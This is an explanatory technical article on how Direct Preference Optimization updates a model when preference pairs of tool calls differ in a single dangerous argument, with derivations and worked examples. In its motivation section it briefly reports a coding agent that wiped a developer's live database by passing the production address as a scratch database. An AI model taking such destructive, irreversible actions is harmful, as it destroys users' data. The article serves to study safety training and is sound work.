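# How preference training acts on tool calls that differ in one dangerous argument

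## What is a preference pair that differs in one argument?

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is better. Until 2023, developers used such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shortcut, now widely used and known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs without a reward model.

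An AI agent is a language model that acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a short structured text that contains the name of a function and values for its inputs, which are called arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function. Developers can build preference pairs from tool calls as they do from any other text. In the narrowest case, the two calls differ in only one argument, which is safe in the better call and dangerous in the worse one.

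### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which are often words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36.

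A product of hundreds of such numbers is vanishingly small, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.11 − 0.69 − 0.22 = −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

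The sum has one term for each token, and each term depends on everything before that token. The same word can therefore have different log-probabilities in two responses if the text before it differs.

### The running example

Suppose a user asks an agent to test a database migration on staging. A migration is a scripted change to the structure of a database. Staging is a copy of the system that developers keep for tests, while production is the live system with real data in it. The agent has a tool called `run_migration` with two arguments: `database` sets the target, and `drop_existing` sets whether the tool first deletes the tables already there. The chosen call, which training should favour given this prompt, is:

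```
{"name": "run_migration", "arguments": {"database": "staging", "drop_existing": true}}
```

The rejected call, which training should disfavour, is:

```
{"name": "run_migration", "arguments": {"database": "production", "drop_existing": true}}
```

Both calls are correct JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields inside braces. They also fit the tool's schema, which declares the allowed arguments and their values, so a format check would accept either. Deleting the old tables is a normal way to start a clean test on staging, but in production the same setting erases live data.

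The two calls fall into parts as follows.

| Part | Chosen call | Rejected call |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | `{"name": "run_migration", "arguments": {"database": "` | the same |
| Differing span | `staging` | `production` |
| Shared suffix | `", "drop_existing": true}}` | the same |

The shared prefix has the same context in both calls because the prompt is the same. The differing span contains all the tokens that encode the value on which the calls differ. The shared suffix is also the same in both calls, but its tokens follow `staging` in one and `production` in the other. For now, assume that each database name is a single token, so that the differing span is just the first differing token, which is the token at the first position where the two calls differ.

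Preference pairs that differ in one argument occur in real data. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 4.5 million tool-calling preference pairs, includes one in which a user wants the latest price of Bitcoin. The two calls differ only in the currency, which is "usd" in the chosen call and "USD" in the rejected one. A case-sensitive service would refuse the rejected call. This mistake would make a request fail rather than destroy a database, but the pair has the same structure.

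### The DPO loss

DPO works with two copies of the model. One is the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. The other, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before preference training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the reference model's probabilities as fixed quantities, so only the trained model's probabilities can move. Write $y^+$ for the chosen call and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The margin is

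$$\Delta = \big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen call over the rejected one, in log-probability. The second measures the same for the reference model. The margin is the difference, that is, how much further the trained model leans towards the chosen call than it did at the outset. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is for one pair

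$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive inputs. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from a standard model of human choice, in which $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response. The constant $\beta$ multiplies the margin, so it determines how large the margin must be before the loss flattens out. Pötzsch and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their training runs.

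Suppose that after the shared prefix the reference model gives `staging` a probability of 0.90 and `production` 0.02, a gap of 3.81 between their log probabilities. Training raises `staging` to 0.95 and lowers `production` to 0.005, which widens the gap to 5.25, while every other token in both calls keeps the same probability. The margin is the increase in the gap, 1.44. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.624.

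The starting loss, 0.693, is the natural logarithm of 2. It is the same for every pair because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, which makes the margin zero. This holds even when the model already gives the safe value a much higher probability, as in these numbers. DPO rewards a change in preference relative to the reference model, so a pair that the model would already get right still produces a training signal.

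How it pushes depends on the gradient. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training takes a small step the opposite way. Apart from that change of sign, the gradient of one pair's loss is the direction in which that one example pushes the model. For DPO it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

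$\nabla_\theta$ means "the gradient with respect to the parameters". The bracket contains the direction that makes the chosen call more probable, minus the direction that makes the rejected call more probable. The factor in front is a single number for the whole pair and sets the size of the step. It starts at $\beta/2$, shrinks as the margin grows, and rises if the model starts to rank the rejected call above the chosen one. The reference model is frozen, so it has no gradient and enters only through $\Delta$.

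### Why builders make such pairs

In many dangerous tool calls, nearly all of the text is harmless. In July 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account, in which the agent ran a command for comparing database structures and gave the live database's address in the parameter meant for a "shadow" database. Prisma, the company that makes the command, says a shadow database is a scratch copy that the tool wipes at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes the same mix-up. The project lost all 22 tables, though the developer could restore most of the content.

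The same command would have been routine if that one field had held the address of a throwaway database. Antipov is right to also blame the unrestricted access that the developer had granted, since narrower permissions would have contained the error whatever the agent wrote. But training can help only by changing what the model puts in that field, and there is little reason to make the model less willing to compare database structures in general.

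A second reason is that the dangerous call may be too rare to collect. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, both responses in a pair are sampled from the reference model, and people then label the better one. If an agent writes `production` by mistake in one call out of 10,000, two samples for each of 1,000 prompts give 2,000 calls and an expected 0.2 mistakes. The data most likely contain no example of the error that matters most. A builder who writes the rejected call deliberately can have an example for every prompt.

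Preference pairs for agents often differ in much more than one argument. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored whole outputs, rating safety from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certain no risk), and kept a pair only if its scores on the quality being trained were at least 2 points apart. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), which studies invented tool use, the chosen response may be an honest statement that the required tool is missing, and the rejected one a fabricated call. Such pairs are well suited to teaching a model when to act at all. They are less suited to teaching it which database to name, because the two responses can differ in wording, length and choice of tool, and a single label covers all of these differences.

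### How builders make near-identical pairs

The most detailed method comes from a neighbouring field. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) train models to extract information from clinical messages or scientific abstracts as JSON records. Each record has a label from a fixed list and the passage that supports it, and some records also link to others. Most of the output is field names and punctuation. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up about 20% of the output on the clinical data and 13% on the scientific data.

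For a rejected output, Fodeh and colleagues take the correct one and damage it as little as possible while keeping it valid under the schema. First they run their model on held-out texts with known answers and count how often it confuses each label with each other label. They then pick a record from a correct output, favouring those whose labels the model often gets wrong, and draw a replacement label with probability

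$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b) + \epsilon}{\sum_{b'} \big(C(a,b') + \epsilon\big)}$$

where $C(a,b)$ is the number of times the model wrote label $b$ when $a$ was correct, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Everything else in the record stays as it was. In one of their examples, from a message by a doctor, the words "No worries!" carry the label `PartnershipProvider`. The rejected output changes it to `PartnershipPatient` and keeps the finer sub-label and the quoted words.

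The rejected output should be valid under the schema, because otherwise the model could widen the margin by learning to avoid missing brackets, without learning anything about the label. About 60% of the pairs come from the model's own confusions and 40% from ambiguities that expert annotators had identified. Some pairs are not one-value swaps, because the rejected output lacks a record or contains an extra one.

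The method has not yet been tested on tool calls; Fodeh and colleagues mention tool arguments only as a place where the same kind of near-identical outputs could arise. The edit is easy to apply to the staging call, since it only replaces the database name with another that the schema allows. The confusion counts work less well. If the agent never wrote `production` for `staging` in the held-out runs, $C$ is zero for that swap and only $\epsilon$ gives it any chance of being selected. For rare, catastrophic errors, the expert's list is probably the better source, because a database administrator knows which values are dangerous before the agent tries them.

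Other builders use models to produce the errors. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a project on the safety of models that handle images and text, used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to corrupt good sequences of tool use and built 18,654 pairs. The corruptions include leaving out a necessary tool and inserting fabricated content, so an edit can change much of the response. Pötzsch and colleagues had six small models attempt each call and kept the attempts that deviated from a reference answer. The smallest model failed mostly by making no tool call, which accounted for up to 75% of its rejected responses. Wrong arguments were more common among the larger models, at up to 50%. That collection contains one-argument pairs only by chance. Its automatic check measures only disagreement with the reference answer, so some rejected calls may be acceptable. A deliberate edit avoids this problem as long as the prompt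 determines which value is right, as a request to use staging does.

After the edit, the two calls are almost identical, but the loss still sums a term for every token in both. What happens to the tokens before the database name, which both calls share in the same context? How does training change the probabilities of `staging` and `production`, where the calls first differ? What happens to `"drop_existing": true`, which is the same in both calls but follows a safe name in one and a dangerous name in the other?

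## Why do the tokens before the difference drop out of the update?

DPO subtracts the log-probability of one call from that of the other. Every token in the shared prefix has the same log-probability in both calls, so it cancels, and neither the loss nor its gradient contains a term for it. In the staging example, the first token with a term is the database name. Real data and software can break the conditions this cancellation depends on. Even when the terms cancel, training can still change the probability of the prefix indirectly.

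### The subtraction

Let $m$ be the position of the first differing token, and let $s$ be the shared prefix, which occupies positions 1 to $m-1$. The sum that gives each call's log-probability splits at $m$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m-1} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) + \sum_{t=m}^{T^+} \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m-1} \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) + \sum_{t=m}^{T^-} \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

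$T^+$ and $T^-$ are the lengths of the two calls in tokens. The first sum is the same in both lines, because the same model scores the same tokens in the same context. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only the terms from position $m$ onward.

Suppose the trained model gives the whole prefix a probability of 0.60, and then gives `staging` a probability of 0.95 and `production` 0.005. Ignoring the suffix, the log-probabilities are −0.56 for the chosen call and −5.81 for the rejected one, a gap of 5.25. If the prefix had a probability of only 0.06, the log-probabilities would be −2.86 and −8.11, and the gap would still be 5.25.

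The reference model scores the same prefix in the same context, so its two prefix sums cancel in the same way. What remains of the margin is easiest to write with the log-ratio of each token, which is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. With $a_t$ for this log-ratio, the notation of *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the margin is

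$$\Delta = \sum_{t=m}^{T^+} a^+_t - \sum_{t=m}^{T^-} a^-_t$$

The prefix terms cancel at every setting of the parameters, not only at the current one. Their difference is therefore a constant zero, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the part of each call from position $m$ onward, the gradient of the loss becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x, s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x, s)\big]$$

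The factor in front depends on the pair only through $\Delta$, so the prefix probability doesn't affect the size of the step either.

Fodeh and colleagues derive the same result for their JSON records. They place the cut at the first position where the tokens differ or where one output ends. The second case occurs when one output matches the beginning of the other exactly but stops earlier, for example when a list is missing its last record.

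### The same pair with a longer prompt

Another way to see the cancellation is to move the shared prefix into the prompt. The probability of a call is the probability of the prefix times the probability of the rest given the prefix:

$$\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x, s)$$

The rejected call has the same first factor, so that factor cancels in their ratio. A pair with prompt $x$ and full calls $y^+$ and $y^-$ therefore has the same DPO loss, and produces the same updates, as a pair with the longer prompt $x, s$ and the shortened responses $r^+$ and $r^-$. For the staging pair, the longer prompt ends with the quotation mark that opens the database name, and the responses start with `staging` and `production`.

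Training software already relies on this. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, shows one example pair in two formats. The first has the prompt "The sky is" and the responses " blue." and " green.", while the second has only the two full sentences. For the second format, the trainer automatically extracts the prompt from the two responses, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

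Microsoft used the idea at scale to train phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply change the chance that a solution turns out right. The developers estimated this chance by sampling many continuations from a given point and checking the answers, and they split each solution into smaller and smaller segments until they had isolated these tokens. In each training pair, everything before the pivotal token was the prompt, and the chosen and rejected responses were one token each. The developers produced more than 200,000 such pairs, mostly from multiple-choice questions and mathematics. They reasoned that the signal should come from the first tokens after two texts diverge.

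Step-DPO, a method for training mathematical reasoning, works with whole steps instead of tokens. *GAW-PO* (2026) summarises it as finding the first wrong step in a solution, then contrasting a correct and an incorrect continuation of the correct steps before it.

A pivotal-token pair stops after one token, whereas a pair of full tool calls continues with the rest of the database name, if there is any, and with `drop_existing`. Moving the prefix into the prompt leaves the loss unchanged, but cutting off these later tokens changes it.

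### Three conditions

The prefix tokens cancel only if both sides have the same tokens, in the same context, with the same coefficient. Otherwise, some part of the prefix stays in the update.

A token's context is everything before it, including the system instructions, the list of available tools, the conversation and any text the agent writes before the call. Many agents write a sentence or more of reasoning first. If that reasoning differs between the two responses, the shared prefix ends there, and the JSON up to the database name is no longer part of it, although it reads the same in both. Truncation can also make the contexts differ. If the software shortens over-long examples by cutting tokens from the start, a rejected call that is longer than the chosen one loses more of its prompt.

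*Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) makes the looser claim that DPO struggles to update the model on any token that appears in both responses, even when the contexts differ. The two copies of such a token do push in opposite directions, and these pushes may nearly cancel when the contexts are similar, but they are guaranteed to cancel exactly only when the contexts are identical.

The coefficient is the number by which the loss multiplies each token's gradient. DPO applies the same $\beta$ and the same factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to every token of both calls. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* treats this uniformity as a weakness, since tokens differ in importance, but for the shared prefix it is exactly what makes the terms cancel. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write ten preference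 losses in one general form, with a coefficient $d_w$ on the gradient of the chosen response and $d_l$ on that of the rejected one. In that form, the prefix contributes

$$(d_w - d_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)$$

to the update. For DPO the coefficients are equal and this is zero. If $d_w$ were 5% larger than $d_l$, the update would push the whole prefix up at 5% of the strength with which it pushes down the rejected ending. Coefficients can differ when a loss divides each call's log-probability by its own length, or when it contains an extra term for the chosen call alone.

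### Where the first difference falls

The cancellation happens token by token, and token boundaries need not match the argument's boundaries. A tokeniser, which converts text into tokens, gives common strings a single token and splits rarer ones into several. The table shows how a tokeniser might divide three pairs of values.

| Chosen value | Rejected value | Part of the value in the shared prefix | First differing token, chosen / rejected |
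|---|---|---|---|
| `staging` | `production` | none | `staging` / `production` |
| `100` | `10000` | `100` | `}` / `00` |
| `/srv/app/tmp` | `/srv/app` | `/srv/app` | `/` / `"` |

The second row could come from a payment tool, with amounts of 100 and 10000. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 10000 into `100` and `00`, so both amounts begin with the token `100`, which cancels. The calls first differ at the next token, where one closes the JSON and the other continues the number. With a tokeniser that splits numbers into single digits, the calls would share the tokens `1`, `0`, `0` and again first differ after them.

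In the third row, an agent should delete a temporary folder, but the dangerous call names its parent directory. The safe path begins with the entire dangerous path, so the first differing token in the rejected call is the closing quotation mark. Training therefore first acts on whether the path ends there.

Spaces also affect how text is split into tokens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt. One of the tokens that gained probability was "Yes" with a space in front, which has its own entry in the vocabulary. Tool calls can differ in spacing by accident. If one program writes the chosen call with a space after each colon and another writes the rejected call without spaces, the token sequences can diverge at the first field, well before the database name, and the model would also learn a preference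 about spacing. Spaces matter again when the prefix is moved into the prompt. Hugging Face's toy pair puts the space in " blue." rather than in the prompt, which suits tokenisers that store a word together with the space before it. Cutting in the middle of a token would change the token sequence, so the two versions of the pair would no longer be equivalent.

It is therefore safer to look for the first difference in the final token sequences than in the original text, especially for tool calls, because builders often store them as structured data that a template turns into text only at training time.

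The order of the fields also affects which tokens cancel. Fodeh and colleagues note that the number of cancelled tokens depends on the task and on how the software writes out the record. Here, `drop_existing` and its value come after the difference, so they keep their own terms in the update. If the migration tool listed `drop_existing` before `database`, both would be part of the shared prefix and would cancel.

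### Dropout and rounding

The derivation assumes that the model gives the prefix exactly the same probabilities in both calls. During training this may be only approximately true. One cause is dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero at each step. If the software runs the two calls as separate sequences, each has its own random selection. The prefix then has slightly different log-probabilities and gradients in the two runs, and a small random remainder stays in the update.

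The remainder isn't systematically biased toward either call, so most of it averages out over many steps. Developers can also avoid it by turning dropout off. Hugging Face has shipped its DPO trainer with dropout off by default, and the documentation of EasyDeL, another training library, lists the same default "for deterministic behavior".

Rounding errors are harder to remove completely. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and one common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. A long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the length of a sequence and its place in the batch. Two runs over an identical prefix can give values that differ in the last digits. These errors are normally tiny compared with the difference between `staging` and `production`, but anyone who tests the cancellation should expect a result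 close to zero, not exactly zero.

### How the prefix can still change

Training can still affect the prefix even though the prefix has no loss term of its own. Some published descriptions seem to contradict the derivation unless the reader keeps these two facts separate.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that every token gets a gradient in DPO. This is correct for the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to each vocabulary token before it converts them to probabilities. The software usually runs the two calls separately, so each prefix position has one set of logits in the chosen run and another in the rejected run. If a prefix token has probability 0.6 at the start of training and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss gradient for that token's logit is −0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.02 in the chosen run and +0.02 in the rejected run. But both runs use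 the same parameters, and training adds their contributions to get the gradient for each parameter, so the prefix token's two contributions cancel.

The parameters still get a gradient through the prefix positions. In a transformer, each position has an internal vector called a hidden state, and attention feeds information from earlier positions into later ones. When the model predicts the database name, it uses the hidden states at the user's request, at `run_migration` and at `"database"`. The probability of `staging` therefore depends on those hidden states, and the gradient flows back through them to the weights that produced them. For instance, training can improve the choice of database by changing how the model represents the word "staging" in the user's request.

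Those same weights also help predict the prefix, so the update can still change the prefix's probability. Consider a made-up model with two parameters, $w$ and $v$. Its prefix is a single token with probability $\sigma(w)$. At the argument, it gives `staging` the probability $\sigma(v+w)$ and `production` the rest. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two calls is then $v+w$, with no prefix term. Training widens this difference, so it raises both parameters. If $w$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the prefix probability rises from 0.731 to 0.750. If the probability of `staging` were $\sigma(v-w)$ instead, training would lower $w$, and at $w = 0.9$ the prefix probability would be 0.711.

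For a real model and a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of the prefix is approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^+ \mid x, s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r^- \mid x, s) \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It is positive if the update from the later tokens points in a direction that also makes the prefix more probable, and negative if that direction makes the prefix less probable. Yuan and colleagues use the same approximation for whole responses. In one of their theorems, the change before the differing token is about zero, but the theorem assumes that training can adjust the probabilities at each position independently. Real models share their weights across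 positions, so the theorem does not rule out a drift in the prefix's probability.

They also analyse a more realistic simplified model, in which the hidden states are fixed and training changes only the last layer, which turns hidden states into logits. If the calls ended at the database name, one training step would raise the logit of `staging` and lower that of `production` at every position whose hidden state resembles the one at the argument. The probability of an ordinary prefix token, such as a field name, would change only because these two tokens became more or less probable at its position. Neither is likely to appear where a field name belongs in well-formed JSON, so the change would be very small. Real training usually changes deeper layers too, so the update can affect the prefix in more ways.

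*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on training dialogue models for autism intervention, objects that plain DPO can send gradient to irrelevant tokens and disrupt well-formed shared context. Tokens before the first difference get no direct push, so DPO can disrupt them only through shared weights. The objection applies more strongly to tokens after the difference, because they keep their own terms in the update.

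Similarity between the two calls also needs careful reading. Yuan and colleagues show that a large inner product between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses can make both probabilities rise or fall together, and that shared tokens increase this inner product. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". For some of the identical tokens, the gradients in the two responses were almost perfectly aligned. For the opening words "It has a", which have the same context in both, the alignment must be perfect. Yet this part of the similarity is harmless. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the prefix, and $g_+$ and $g_-$ the gradients of the two endings. The condition under which the chosen response becomes more probable is

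$$\langle g_s + g_+,\; g_s + g_- \rangle \le \lVert g_s + g_+ \rVert^2$$

The squared length of $g_s$ appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so a longer shared prefix can make the two gradients much more similar without making the chosen call more likely to lose probability. The prefix still affects the condition through the inner product of $g_s$ with $g_+ - g_-$, which also governs the drift.

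Builders can measure the drift, but the usual training charts don't show it separately. Hugging Face's trainer logs a reward for each response, which is $\beta$ times the change in its total log-probability, and the margin between the two rewards. If the log-probability of the prefix falls by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, both rewards fall by 0.05 and the margin stays the same. When both rewards fall, the cause may therefore be a less probable function name, a less probable database name, or both. Logging the prefix's log-probability separately would distinguish these cases.

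### Computing the prefix once

The shared tokens cancel because the model processes identical beginnings identically, which also makes it possible to save computing time. Standard DPO software processes the prompt twice, once with each response. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) put the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence, so the model processes the prompt only once. This works because a language model computes each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the responses can't affect the prompt's hidden states.

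Wang and Hegde place the rejected response after the chosen one in the same sequence. They use a custom attention mask, a table of which positions can draw on which others, to stop the rejected response from using the chosen one. They also number the positions of the rejected response as if it came directly after the prompt. Each response then gets the same log-probabilities as it would in the standard set-up.

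Across six preference datasets, training on a machine with eight H100 processors was about 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as with a standard fast attention program. The gain was largest for long examples whose prompts were much longer than their responses. When Wang and Hegde also packed several short examples into one sequence, most datasets trained about 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as with packing alone. Models trained with both techniques did about as well on the conversation test MT-Bench as those trained the standard way, scoring 7.0 to 7.4 against 7.0 to 7.2.

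Wang and Hegde share only the prompt, but the same reasoning covers the shared part of two tool calls. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, their formula for the ideal speed-up with $p$ shared tokens and $c$ further tokens in each response is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

For a 500-token prompt and two 300-token calls, sharing the prompt alone cuts the number of tokens processed by a factor of 1.45. If the calls are identical for their first 250 tokens, sharing those too raises the factor to 1.88. The software processes the shared tokens only once, but it must still backpropagate through them. If it stored their hidden states and treated them as fixed, training could no longer change how the model represents the request or the function name, and the updates would differ from those of ordinary DPO.

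### A correct prefix gets no direct support

The cancellation mostly helps a builder who wants to change only the database name, because the rejected call does not directly train the model to avoid `run_migration`. The drawback is that the chosen call does not directly train the model to use it either.

Suppose the model writes the prefix with probability 0.40, because it often chooses a different tool for this request. Training raises the probability of `staging` after the prefix from 0.90 to 0.95. If we ignore the suffix, the probability of the correct call rises from 0.36 to 0.38. It cannot exceed 0.40 unless the prefix becomes more probable, even if the model always chooses the right database after the prefix. The margin does not reflect this limit, because it would be the same if the prefix had probability 0.99.

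Fodeh and colleagues identify this gap in their own setting. They write that DPO provides "no direct restoration signal" when the model has low confidence in a correct token before the first difference. They add a loss term that raises the probability of chosen tokens when it is below a threshold, which trains the prefix directly again. An agent that already picks the right tool and writes valid JSON almost every time has little to gain from this term. For an agent that does not, pairs that differ in one argument are poorly suited to fixing the problem, and ordinary training on correct calls is more direct.

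## What does training change at the dangerous argument itself?

The two calls have the same text up to the database name, where only the next token differs. Part of the calculation therefore cancels here too, so the update raises the score of `staging`, lowers the score of `production` by the same amount and leaves every other token's score unchanged. This is exact if training can set each score separately. In a real model it can't, so other tokens can gain as well, and in some experiments the chosen token itself lost probability.

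### Two logits move

The softmax function turns the logits, one score $z_v$ for each token $v$, into probabilities. In logarithms, with $s$ again for the shared prefix,

$$\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, s) = z_v - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The second term, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every token at a given position. Let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be the logits of `staging` and `production`, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ their probabilities. The normaliser cancels when we subtract the log-probabilities, so $\log p_+ - \log p_- = z_+ - z_-$.

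If the calls ended at the database name, a step of size $\eta$ would therefore add $k = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to $z_+$, subtract $k$ from $z_-$ and change no other logit. Suppose the model gives `staging` a probability of 0.6, `production` 0.1 and one other token 0.3. The table shows the two halves of the update separately, in units of $k$.

| | `staging` (0.6) | `production` (0.1) | third token (0.3) |
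|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change from raising the chosen token | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Logit change from lowering the rejected token | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Total logit change | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The last row follows from the row above it. For a small step, a token's log-probability changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by probability. Here the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. For the safe token this gives

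$$k\,(1 - p_+ + p_-)$$

which is 0.5$k$ in the example and can never be negative. Yuan and colleagues print the two probabilities with opposite signs in the main text of their 2024 paper, which would give 1.5. The proof in their appendix has the correct signs. The value 1.5 is in fact the rate at which the dangerous token's log-probability falls.

The third token loses probability even though its logit stays the same, because `staging` gains more weight than `production` loses. The effect is clearer with a larger step. If $z_+$ rises by 1 and $z_-$ falls by 1, the probabilities become 0.83 for `staging`, 0.02 for `production` and 0.15 for the third token. If the model instead started with 0.1 on `staging` and 0.6 on `production`, the third token would gain probability at first.

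### The push does not fade for rare tokens

The step $k$ depends on the margin but not on the dangerous token's probability. At the start of training, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the gradient on each of the two logits has size 0.05, whether the model writes `production` in one call out of ten or one out of 10,000.

By contrast, a penalty on the dangerous token alone, such as $-\log(1 - p_-)$, has a gradient on $z_-$ of exactly $p_-$, which falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 between those two cases. Multiplying the penalty by a constant would still leave the push on the rare error 1,000 times weaker than the push on the common one. The gradient shrinks because the penalty is on the probability itself. A penalty on $\log p_-$ would have a gradient of $1 - p_-$, which is close to 1 for a rare token.

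The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the logits never has a length above $\sqrt{2}$, even as the token's probability approaches zero. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoPO* that DPO's gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, because the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. The divisor does shrink, but for a softmax the numerator shrinks in proportion.

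The two halves of the update do become unequal. If `staging` has probability 0.999, the chosen half raises its logit by only 0.001$k$, and the rejected half raises it by the other 0.999$k$. The paper's loss replaces the logarithm on the rejected side with the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. For a one-token response, the push from the rejected side then starts near full strength and fades as the rejected response's probability falls below its starting value.

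*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) raises a related concern about models that handle images and text. DPO's weighting often does too little to suppress the gradient from "easy negatives", which are rejected responses that the model already gives very low probability. This is because the weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected response is.

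When an argument is rare and destructive, it is useful for training to keep lowering its probability. An agent that makes a million such calls would be expected to name the wrong database 100 times at a probability of 0.0001, and once at 0.000001. The drawback is that training keeps changing shared weights to suppress a token that the model hardly ever writes.

### How far one token pair may have to move

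DPO measures preference over whole calls, so when only one token differs, that token may have to supply the entire margin. Suppose training continues until the preference probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ reaches 0.95. Then

$$\beta\Delta = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \log 19 \approx 2.94$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is about 29.4 nats. A nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms, and one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. If the token pair supplies all of it, the odds of `staging` against `production` must rise by a factor of

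$$e^{29.4} \approx 19^{10} \approx 6 \text{ trillion}$$

In the example, the odds would rise from 6:1 to about 37 trillion:1. Each logit would move by 14.7. The probability of the third token, which does not appear in the pair, would fall from 0.3 to about 0.0000002.

Two unrelated responses of 100 tokens each can reach the same margin through small changes to each token. Each chosen token's log-probability only has to rise by about 0.15 and each rejected token's to fall by as much, which makes the chosen tokens 16% more probable and the rejected ones 14% less. The same loss can therefore result from a slight shift in style in one dataset and near-certainty about a single word in another.

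### What limits the shift

DPO doesn't require a preference probability of 0.95, and a run may stop well before reaching it. But the loss doesn't set a stopping point either. If every request to use staging has `staging` as the chosen value, a larger margin always gives a smaller loss, so the number and size of the training steps limit how large the margin gets.

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ slows the growth only gradually. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats and 0.05 at 29.4 nats. Some optimisers, such as RMSProp, weaken this slowing further because they divide each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so a uniformly smaller gradient doesn't lead to proportionally smaller steps. In a mixed dataset, though, pairs with large margins still lose influence relative to the others.

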